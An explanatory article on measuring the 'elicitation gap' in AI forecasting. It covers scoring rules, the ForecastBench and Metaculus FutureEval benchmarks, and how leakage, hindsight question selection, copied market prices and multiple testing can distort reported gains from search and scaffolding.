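# How much retrieval, scaffolding, ensembling and fine-tuning raise the forecasting accuracy of AI models

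## What a forecasting score measures and what can be added to a bare model

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on a future event, such as a 30% chance that a ceasefire holds until June. People compete at it on public platforms and in tournaments, and those with the best records are called superforecasters. In the last few years, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They can score the probability given by a bare model, which gets only the question and a prompt. The same model usually scores better when researchers give it a news search, lead it through a procedure, combine several of its answers or train it on questions with known outcomes. This work is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference in score, on the same questions, between the bare model and the best system built on it.

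The gap is easy to misread, partly because forecasters use several scoring scales with no simple conversion between them and because "plain use" means something different on each of the main benchmarks.

### The task

A forecasting question needs a deadline and resolution criteria, which define in advance what would count as a yes. For example, in a tournament in early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15. The forecaster gives a probability between 0 and 1, and once the deadline passes, the question resolves yes or no. Other questions have numerical answers. In the same tournament, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, which required forecasters to spread probability over a range of values.

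A language model's training data end at some date, the training cutoff, and the model has no information about later events unless somebody supplies it. A model with a cutoff the previous summer can only guess at the OpenAI filing from how such filings usually go and from what the company had revealed by then.

When researchers test a model on questions that have already resolved, the model may have seen the answers even if they came after its stated training cutoff. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) warn in *ForecastBench* that cutoff dates are usually estimates from the main body of training data, and that later rounds of training may add newer facts. A live test uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers cannot be in the training data.

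### From a probability to a score

The most common measure is the Brier score. If *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the score on one question is

(*f* − *o*)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Somebody who says 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Somebody who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 the usual mark of an uninformed forecast.

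Why square the error, instead of simply giving credit for the probability placed on the right answer? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has a good example with a die. The honest chance of a six is about 17%. Under the simple rule, a forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 points a roll, and one who says 5% averages 0.80, so it pays to exaggerate. A scoring rule is "proper" if honesty gives the best score on average, and the Brier score passes. When the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected Brier score works out as

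(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, which is smallest at *f* = *p*. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

The right-hand term depends on the question, and no amount of skill removes it. A Brier score of 0.15 might therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another. In Metaculus' bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who gave each of them a 20% chance of Yes would have scored 0.16 without reading any. (This score is calculated from the published share, which nobody knew beforehand.) Readers can learn very little about what a system added by comparing its score on one question set with a model's score on another.

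Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Complete certainty in the right answer scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log score is also proper, and it differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if right and loses 2.3 if wrong, while the same move adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score if wrong. An addition that only prevents a few extremely overconfident errors could therefore improve a Metaculus score substantially but barely change the Brier score. Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

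The peer score compares a forecaster with the other participants on the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each other participant's, multiplied by 100. Suppose three bots give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and it happens. Their peer scores are +37.9, −5.3 and −32.6, which sum to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. An easy question gives no forecaster an advantage, but the score depends on who else takes part. Metaculus' own GPT-4o bot finished 4th in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, with only small changes to its prompt and news source. Metaculus takes this as some evidence that the rest of the field had improved.

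In its bot tournaments, Metaculus uses the "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes. With two participants, this becomes the head-to-head score, which Metaculus uses to compare a team of bots with a team of expert humans. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the humans' probability. If the humans gave that outcome 80% and the bots gave it 65.5%, the ratio is about 0.82 and the bots score −20.

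ForecastBench, the other benchmark that matters here, moved to a different headline number in March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

100 × (1 − √Brier),

where the root comes after the averaging over questions. Perfect foresight scores 100, constant 50% forecasts score 50, and certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 0. A forecaster who says 0.7 for everything that happens and 0.3 for everything that does not gets exactly 70. The index is not a percentage of correct answers: saying 51% for events that happen and 49% for those that do not puts the forecaster on the right side every time and earns 51.

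Taking the square root makes the same Brier improvement worth more index points when the system was already good. An improvement from 0.20 to 0.18 adds about 2.3 points, and one from 0.10 to 0.08 adds about 3.3. At the time of the change, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103, a difference of 0.017, or 2.7 index points.

Kučinskas and colleagues also withdrew a claim that the index is strictly proper. For a single question, it reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, as in the die example. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In their simulation with ten independent questions, the best-scoring forecast was already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions.

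### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies forecasting, runs ForecastBench. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the two halves:

- 250 market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
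- 250 dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series, such as whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of 30-year expected inflation will be higher in a year's time, or whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average.

The overall score gives the two halves equal weight. Dataset questions can carry several resolution dates, from a week out to ten years.

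Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For dataset questions, it fits a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. For market questions on the main board, it subtracts the market's Brier score. These adjustments allow a 2026 model to be compared with the superforecasters, 39 people who forecast once, in July 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the result, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that such a comparison is partly extrapolation. The institute says much the same in its own caveats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters and that a new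 human round was planned for that autumn.

Because of this adjustment, index values from different dates are not directly comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, found that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The index fell because its formula adds the average difficulty of the current question pool back in before taking the root, and the pool had become harder.

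There are two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard ranks models without tools, fine-tuning or a scaffold (a program that leads the model through steps and checks). The Tournament leaderboard is open to any system, including those submitted by outside teams. A new entrant joins the main leaderboards after 50 days, to allow enough questions to resolve. Until then, a preliminary leaderboard ranks it on dataset questions alone.

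Even the Baseline board does not test completely bare models, because the prompts for dataset questions include a recent value of the quantity being forecast, usually about ten days old, with an explanation. Its prompts for market questions include no such help, but the institute's own runs on the Tournament board include the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that several models given the price more or less copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market.

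### FutureEval

Metaculus began its bot tournaments in 2024 and has run them under the name FutureEval since February 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard of models, tournaments for bots, and a human baseline.

For the model leaderboard, Metaculus runs each major model through the same simple bot on most of the platform's open questions. The bot does one news search and gives the model a summary of the results and a prompt of about thirty lines. Following the prompt, the model writes down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and then a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot combines five such forecasts into the one it submits. The prompt has stayed nearly the same since 2024, so differences between these bots mostly reflect the model.

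Developers can enter any system they like in the tournaments. The main tournament runs every four months and offers $50,000 in prizes, and a small one runs every two weeks. The spring 2026 edition had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, and 297 scored questions. Unlike ForecastBench, it included numeric and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which allows a comparison between a developer's elaborate system and a plain bot using the same model, on the same questions at the same time.

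The bots are compared with ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records. The Pros answer a random subset of the bot questions, hidden from the bots. In the 2025 tournament for which Metaculus gives details, bots had two hours per question, while Pros had two days and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot selected. The Pro team won clearly in that tournament, but by spring 2026 the difference between the two teams was no longer statistically significant.

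### From a bare model upwards

Take the OpenAI filing question again, and imagine building up a forecaster for it.

The simplest prompt asks the model for a number and accepts no other text, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. A better prompt has the model reason in writing first, on a "scratchpad", perhaps by working through a list like the one in Metaculus' template. Both prompts add only instructions, so the model still counts as bare.

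The next addition is retrieval, in which a program queries a news service and pastes the results into the prompt. The model can then take account of, for example, last week's report that the company has hired banks. Simple retrieval runs one search, while in agentic search the model reads the results and decides what to look for next.

A scaffold is a longer procedure that splits the work into stages. Metaculus describes the bot that won its tournament in the second quarter of 2025, built and then made public by a hobbyist or student going by Panshul42. The bot uses a search process of six or seven steps to write one report on the "outside view" (how often things of this kind happen) and another on the "inside view" (what is particular about this case).

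The same bot then asks three models for a total of five final predictions. This is an ensemble, which combines several forecasts into one, often by taking the median, in the hope that their errors partly cancel. Some developers also apply a statistical correction to the result if their system's past forecasts have been too close to 50% or too extreme.

Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It trains the model further on questions with known outcomes, so that forecasts closer to the truth become more likely. This generally requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, so it is less widely available than better prompting.

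The gains from these steps do not necessarily add up. Five forecasts that rest on the same misleading article will be wrong in the same direction, and combining them will not help much. A step also may not improve accuracy. In 2024, Karger and colleagues tested an early version of this sequence of steps, with seven set-ups ranging from zero-shot prompting to an ensemble of three models and three prompts, and found that supplying the models with news articles did not raise accuracy.

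### The elicitation gap depends on where it starts

For a model *M* and a set of questions *Q*, the gap in Brier points is

gap = Brier(*M* used plainly, on *Q*) − Brier(best system built on *M*, on *Q*).

On scales where higher is better, the order of subtraction reverses. The two scores have to come from the same model and the same questions. If the system uses a newer model, part of the apparent gain comes from progress in models. If the questions differ, part of it may come from a difference in difficulty, which an adjustment such as ForecastBench's corrects only approximately. The forecasts should also be made at about the same time, since a forecaster who answers a week later has another week of news.

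The two benchmarks differ on what "plainly" means. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that its baseline bots get current news and combine five forecasts, while ForecastBench's do neither.

| Starting point | What the model gets besides question and prompt | Forecasts combined |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, Baseline board | Recent value of the data series on dataset questions; nothing on market questions | None |
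| ForecastBench's own runs with market prices | The same, plus a market price about ten days old | None |
| FutureEval, simple baseline bot | News summary from one search | Five |

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a bare model scores 0.20, a simple baseline bot that gives the same model one news search and combines five forecasts scores 0.16, and an elaborate system on that model scores 0.14. The elaborate system improves on the bare model by 0.06 and on the baseline bot by 0.02, so someone who took the second, FutureEval-style figure as the whole effect of elicitation would understate it by a factor of three. Metaculus reports that the best five bots of autumn 2025 beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, which is a gain over simple baseline bots rather than bare models.

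The institute runs its own models on ForecastBench twice on the same questions, with and without a line in the prompt giving the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs on market questions and found a median improvement of about 16 index points per run. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the improvement comes from other people's forecasting, so it would be odd to credit it to the model's ability, but someone who only wanted accurate forecasts would certainly look up the price.

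Bastani and colleagues say that scores from models with basic prompts and no news probably understate what those models could do. They keep the prompting constant to isolate progress in the models themselves, which is sensible for that purpose but makes the scores a poor estimate of the best obtainable forecast. They also expect the distinction between bare and augmented models to become less clear, because a capable enough model with internet access may find the relevant prediction market without being told to. Whether a model counts as bare would then depend on which permissions the tester had switched off.

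## How gains are measured, and what makes them look too large or too small

Suppose a developer adds news search to a model and its Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The search might account for the full 0.03-point improvement. But the gain might also look too large because the developer tried ten kinds of search and reported the one that scored best by luck, or because the search returned a page written after the event.

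Developers can test such a change with a backtest or a live test. In a backtest, they use questions that have already resolved and try to keep later information from the model. This takes hours, costs little, and can be repeated on the same questions whenever the system changes. A live test uses questions that have not yet resolved, so there is no later information to hide, but it is slow and usually small. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, for example, ran from January to mid-April and produced 297 scored questions. Developers can't rerun it fairly on a model with access to today's news, because that news includes the answers.

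### Leakage through search

Most backtests of systems with search rely on the search engine's own date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that these filters are unreliable. In one example, a search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October.

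El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they fetched about 100 pages from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. A language model graded every page for information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

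Web pages revealed later events in several ways. A missile-tracking database first published in 2017 had kept adding launches until 2023. A "related articles" box beside a 2016 article reported a North Korean missile launch of December 2023, which answered the forecasting question. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always help, since one page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also give away the answer. If a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, it is fairly obvious that no war broke out by 2024.

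El Lahib and colleagues tested how leakage affects scores by giving gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major clues. The last score is close to a worst case, because they chose questions for which some page gave the answer away and removed the clean pages that would have diluted the clues. The same model also graded the pages. Clean pages barely improved the score, so practically all of the apparent benefit of search in this test came from leakage.

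This kind of leakage adds directly to the elicitation gap. The bare model has no search, so leakage raises only the score of the system with search.

A perfect date filter would not fully solve the problem, because today's search engines use more recent data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

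### Leakage through training

A model's training data can also contain the answer, since stated cutoff dates are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Biden had met Xi in 2023, it answered that it had no information about a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had reported in October that a November meeting was planned. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolve after the model's release.

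Few questions have resolved since the newest models' training cutoffs, so some researchers have instead used older questions and told models to ignore what they learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before all of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 resolved after all of them. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older group. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 should have removed that advantage, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

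The remaining difference was 0.086 Brier points for models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the others. People sometimes wrongly quote this result as a 52% gap in Brier scores.

Question difficulty explains little of the difference, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one. Over 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the scores still showed an advantage. This is a worry for methods that look for leaks in the text. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's rationale into separate claims and dating each one, so that only claims from before the cutoff count towards the forecast. That should catch open references to later events, but it might not catch a model that already leans towards the right answer and finds legitimate reasons for it.

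Another common check compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff, and treats much better scores before the cutoff as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check isn't enough on its own, because a model also has more legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. The models should not have been able to memorise the answers, but four of them did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061.

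The same objection applies to some of the evidence from Li and colleagues. On questions from late 2024, a model whose training data covered those months scored 0.136, and one with an earlier cutoff scored 0.204. Some of that difference may come from ordinary familiarity with that autumn's news. The difference is still evidence that the instruction did not fully work, because it was supposed to suppress such familiarity too.

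Even a faint memory of the outcome helps a lot. Suppose an honest forecast misses the truth by *e*, and leaked information moves it a fraction *w* of the way there. The remaining error is (1 − *w*)*e*, so the Brier score improves by

*e*² − (1 − *w*)²*e*² = *w*(2 − *w*)*e*².

If memory of an outcome moves a model's forecast halfway towards what happened, its Brier score improves by 75% as much as it would with full memorisation. Moving 30% of the way gives 51% of that improvement. For example, a model that would forecast 30% without any memory of an event that happened would forecast 65% after moving halfway, improving its score from 0.49 to 0.12.

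To measure how leaked outcomes affect accuracy, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about resolved questions and included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. That copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the benefit was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

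They then looked for leaks in commercial models and found one sign of them. Relative to its predecessors' live forecasts, GPT-5.5 did 0.078 better on questions from just before its December 2025 cutoff than on those from just after, although only 60 questions fell before it. They compared each of five other models with a similar model and found no significant leakage, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.1. A gain of 0.02 in a developer's backtest could be entirely leakage, and such a test would probably miss it.

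Unlike leakage through search, leakage through training also affects the bare model, so it can make the gap look too large or too small. If the bare model's training data contained some of the answers, search has less to add and the gap looks too small.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the model and its search have no access to leaked information. For example, a backtest in 2025 could include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because the question had already resolved. But it could not have resolved Yes before 2026, so a forecaster that knows the test date can deduce that the answer is No, as Paleka and colleagues point out. They found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10% of those in another dataset. Testers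 can avoid it by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer was probably yes. Paleka and colleagues got over 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in that dataset using weak classifiers that exploited this sort of shortcut.

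### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

Several of these problems came up in an argument in 2024, when Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, their system, built on GPT-4o with news search, scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952.

Halawi wrote in September 2024 that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions. He also raised doubts about GPT-4o's real cutoff. His test was informal and posted as a social media thread, so it doesn't settle how good the system was. But other critics noticed that the developers had applied a statistical correction to the system's forecasts and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

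Phan and colleagues tried to filter out articles with later information, but Paleka and colleagues note that such a filter misses some leaks and can introduce its own bias. If a newspaper updates an article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome, the filter removes the whole article, so the system doesn't get the misleading version that a forecaster would have read at the time.

The margin also seems far too small to support the claim. A difference of 0.0018 over 177 questions would be statistically significant only if the per-question differences between the system's and the crowd's Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.012 or less, which would require the two to agree almost perfectly.

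### Replaying the past with frozen news

If filters on the live web let through information from after the forecast date, developers can give the model an archive instead. In September 2026, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues) paired an archive of 18.8 million news articles with 1,568 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. It reserves 230 events from March to May 2026 for testing and uses the earlier ones for training.

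In the environment, the model forecasts each event at three to ten different dates, all at least two days before the market closed. At each date, the model can search the archive, read articles and run calculations before giving its probabilities. The environment removes articles with later dates before ranking the search results, and checks an article's date again when the model opens it. It never shows the model the outcome or the market price. Developers can therefore run the same test on a model released next year, which no live benchmark allows.

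Ye and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the 15 most relevant articles on each event and reject the event if they revealed the outcome. This should remove the worst leaks, but others are still possible. About 59% of the articles are dated by when they were published, so if the archive's crawler collected one after an edit, the edited text carries the earlier date. The models might also have seen some outcomes in training. Claude Opus 4.8 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, but Anthropic released it in May, so its test doesn't meet the stricter rule of using only questions that resolve after a model's release.

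The selection of events also used hindsight. Of 13,920 candidate events for the test period, 230 were kept. One filter kept only events whose market price had moved a lot or had drifted overall towards the eventual outcome. Another kept only events for which the archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast. Both filters probably make search look more useful than it would be on ordinary questions.

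All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested improved when given search and other tools. GPT-5.5's Brier score fell from 0.698 to 0.564, on a version of the score that adds up the errors over all options and runs from 0 (best) to 2. The best score with tools was 0.546, and the market scored 0.498.

A weak starting point can make a method's gain look too large. In their fine-tuning experiment, training improved a small open-weight model's score from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), which is only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the options.

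### How many questions a test needs

In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, and multiplying by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question.

From this spread, one can work out how many questions a test needs to detect a gain of a given size. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is really there), the number is

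*n* ≈ 7.85 × (spread ÷ gain)².

The spread varies. In the second quarter of 2025, the interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41 over 93 questions, which implies a spread of about 42 points.

| Gain per question | Questions needed, spread of 18 | Questions needed, spread of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 140 |
| 5 points | 100 | 550 |
| 2 points | 650 | 3,400 |

A season of the tournament is therefore long enough to detect a 5-point gain if the spread is low, but far too short to detect a 2-point gain. Two systems built on the same model may disagree less than bots and Pros do, which would reduce the number of questions needed. But the formula assumes that questions are independent, and one surprising election result can settle many of them.

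### The best of many attempts

If a developer tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best score, that score will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, assuming the scores are independent and come from the same normal distribution. With a standard error of 1.8 points, as in the comparison above, the winning prompt looks 2.8 points per question better than it is. With a hundred prompts, the bias grows to 2.5 standard errors, or 4.5 points.

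This somewhat overstates the bias, because prompts tested on the same questions have much of their random error in common. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large. Developers can avoid the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

Bold forecasters benefit most from this kind of selection. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts 2025 politics from September 2024 and assumes that one party will win the election. If that party wins, the system beats every honest forecaster on dozens of questions, while a wrong guess goes unnoticed. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

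### Copied market prices

Live tests prevent leakage of outcomes, but a system with search can still find a market price and copy it.

Dominus tested how many ForecastBench entrants do better than the market, using 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions each. The analysis subtracted the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on every question, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to get an interval for the average difference. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. The two closest to significantly beating the market were an AI system called Cassi, whose average Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' median, which was 0.017 better.

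Dominus concludes that no entrant demonstrably beat the price it was shown. The test doesn't quite support this, because it compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, while the prompts included a price about ten days older. The newer price is more accurate (0.0767 against 0.0843, where lower is better), so an entrant that copied the older price exactly would score 0.0076 worse than the benchmark. Some of the 442 entrants may therefore have matched or slightly beaten the price they saw. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it scores against the newer price because tournament systems have tools, and a system with web access could have looked that price up.

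The correction for multiple tests is also very strict. A forecaster passing alone would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001, but 2,000 resamples can't produce one below 0.0005, so none could have done so, however good it was. Cassi, with a p-value of 0.004, would have failed even if the correction had counted only the 90 forecasters that were not clearly worse than the market.

Dominus also argues that Cassi's uncorrected result deserves some weight because the institute had singled it out beforehand. But the institute chose Cassi because it ranked highly on the same leaderboard, so the best-of-many problem remains. It is more reasonable to take the superforecasters' result at face value, though it is based on 57 questions.

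The analysis is good evidence that most entrants add nothing to the market price, but weak evidence that none do. It also can't show which entrants copied the price. One anonymous entrant was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts, but about half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters would often match the market without copying it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

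The obvious fix is to report the score a system would have got by copying the market price. Paleka and colleagues go further and suggest giving every system the market price and measuring only how much it improves on that price.

### Errors that hide gains

Some mistakes make a better system look no better, or even worse. Under the log score, one bug can cancel a season's improvement. Bot developers report that their bots sometimes mistake an open question for a resolved one and submit a near-certain forecast. If a bot gives 1% to what actually happens and every other participant gives it 70%, the bot loses about 425 peer-score points. It would need to gain 5 points on each of 85 other questions to offset this.

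Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built the highest-placing open-source bot of spring 2026, found that it had lost 80 points on one question by mixing up units, and about 150 points in total from ten missed questions.

Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so missing questions can lower a bot's rank. In spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points per question, almost as many as the winner's 18.9, but came fifth because it answered only about 228 of the 297 questions. If it had kept the same average over all of them, it would have come second. The average score on shared questions, together with the rank, therefore gives a better picture of a method's accuracy than the rank alone.

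A change in the number of unusable answers can also look like a change in forecasting ability. When Ye and colleagues let models keep a notebook between forecast dates, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546. But its share of unusable answers also fell from 4.5% to 0.5%, and the scoring program replaces each unusable answer with equal probabilities for all the options. On the forecasts where both versions gave a usable answer, the notebook made no real difference.

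Finally, gains can look too small because testers spend too little on the stronger system, which can be expensive to run. GPT-5.5 with tools cost Ye and colleagues $5.85 per forecast, or nearly $19,000 for the full test. Running fewer searches or making fewer forecasts per question saves money, but several entrants in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament said that cutting the number of forecasts had backfired. Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that news articles did not help, but they had tested only one way of supplying news to the models of that year. Such a null result is weak evidence about what a better search, a newer model or a larger budget would achieve.

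## News retrieval and search

News articles did not help in the 2024 test by Karger and colleagues, which is surprising because news can quickly change a good forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prediction market on whether Elon Musk's company xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On June 27, Musk announced a release just after July 4, and the market's implied probability jumped to 95–99%. Retrieval can supply such news, but how much this helps depends on how the program searches, how outdated the model is and what the question is about.

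### One search, step by step

Karger and colleagues took their retrieval method from a 2024 system by Danny Halawi and colleagues, and many later systems use some version of it. To see how it works, take a multiple-choice question from Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*: how would Uber and Lyft respond if proposed rules on drivers' pay became law in Minnesota by May 2024? The options included planning to leave the market and reducing services. On March 1, 2024, a full pipeline might have gone through these steps:

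1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones. What would the rules require? What have the companies said about them? What did they do when other places passed similar rules?
2. The model turns each of these into search queries, such as "Uber Lyft Minnesota minimum pay".
3. A program sends the queries to a news service and collects the articles.
4. The program drops articles dated after March 1, if this is a backtest. A model then rates the rest for relevance and drops, say, a report on Uber's quarterly earnings.
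5. A model summarises the remaining articles in a few paragraphs.
6. The program puts the summary into a prompt with the question, and the model gives its forecast.

A long forecasting question makes a poor search query. *Automated Oracle*, a review of forecasting agents, reports that splitting the question into several searches works significantly better than running one broad search.

Dai and colleagues used a simpler version. Their program ranked archived news articles by how well their words matched the question, then pasted up to 512 words from each of the top five into the prompt. Without articles, the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B answered that the companies would reduce services, because leaving would be too drastic. When given the five articles, it correctly answered that the companies would plan to leave.

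The most useful articles were probably two from May 2023, already nine months old, which reported that Uber had threatened to cut service over an earlier pay bill and that the governor had vetoed that bill. Retrieval can therefore help by adding relevant old facts to the model's prompt, as well as by supplying new information.

### Letting the model steer

The pipeline above is one-shot: the program fixes the number of searches before anyone has seen a result. Alur and colleagues write agentic search, in which each result shapes the next query, as

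*q* → *E*₁ → *E*₂ → … → *E*ₙ → *p*,

where *q* is the question, each *E* is a batch of evidence and *p* is the probability. One-shot retrieval has only one *E*.

More searching can help a model find the decisive fact, but it can also distract the model from what the question asks. On the Minnesota question, one of the five articles said that the Minneapolis City Council would consider a minimum wage for drivers on February 27. A model with a search tool could look up whether the council had passed it, at what rate per mile, and whether the companies had responded. It might then check whether Uber had left other places after threatening to. A state legislator said in May that the companies had threatened to leave other states and then stayed. That would matter for a question about whether they would really leave, but it could mislead a model here because the question asks only what they would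 say they planned to do.

### The AIA Forecaster

The most detailed tests of search so far come from Alur and colleagues at AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater. In their system, ten agents, normally running OpenAI's reasoning model o3, research a question independently with agentic search. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, for example to check how often something has happened before. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten agents' forecasts. Finally, a fixed formula moves the forecast away from 50% to correct the models' tendency to hedge.

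To isolate the effect of search, they left out the supervisor and the final correction and compared five set-ups on the original ForecastBench questions from July 2024. The one-shot versions wrote three queries per question. The two commercial search services are not named.

| Search method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, one-shot | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
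| Service A, one-shot | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

The best version scored 0.009 better than the version with no search. (The running text gives the best version's score as 0.11435, which makes little difference.) Agentic search improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service, and switching from B to A improved it by about 0.0043 with either method, so the choice of service mattered slightly more. Alur and colleagues suspect that the pages from B contained too little relevant text, whereas A gave direct answers to the agents' questions. The best version also had access to Bridgewater's own collection of news, which an outside developer would have to replace.

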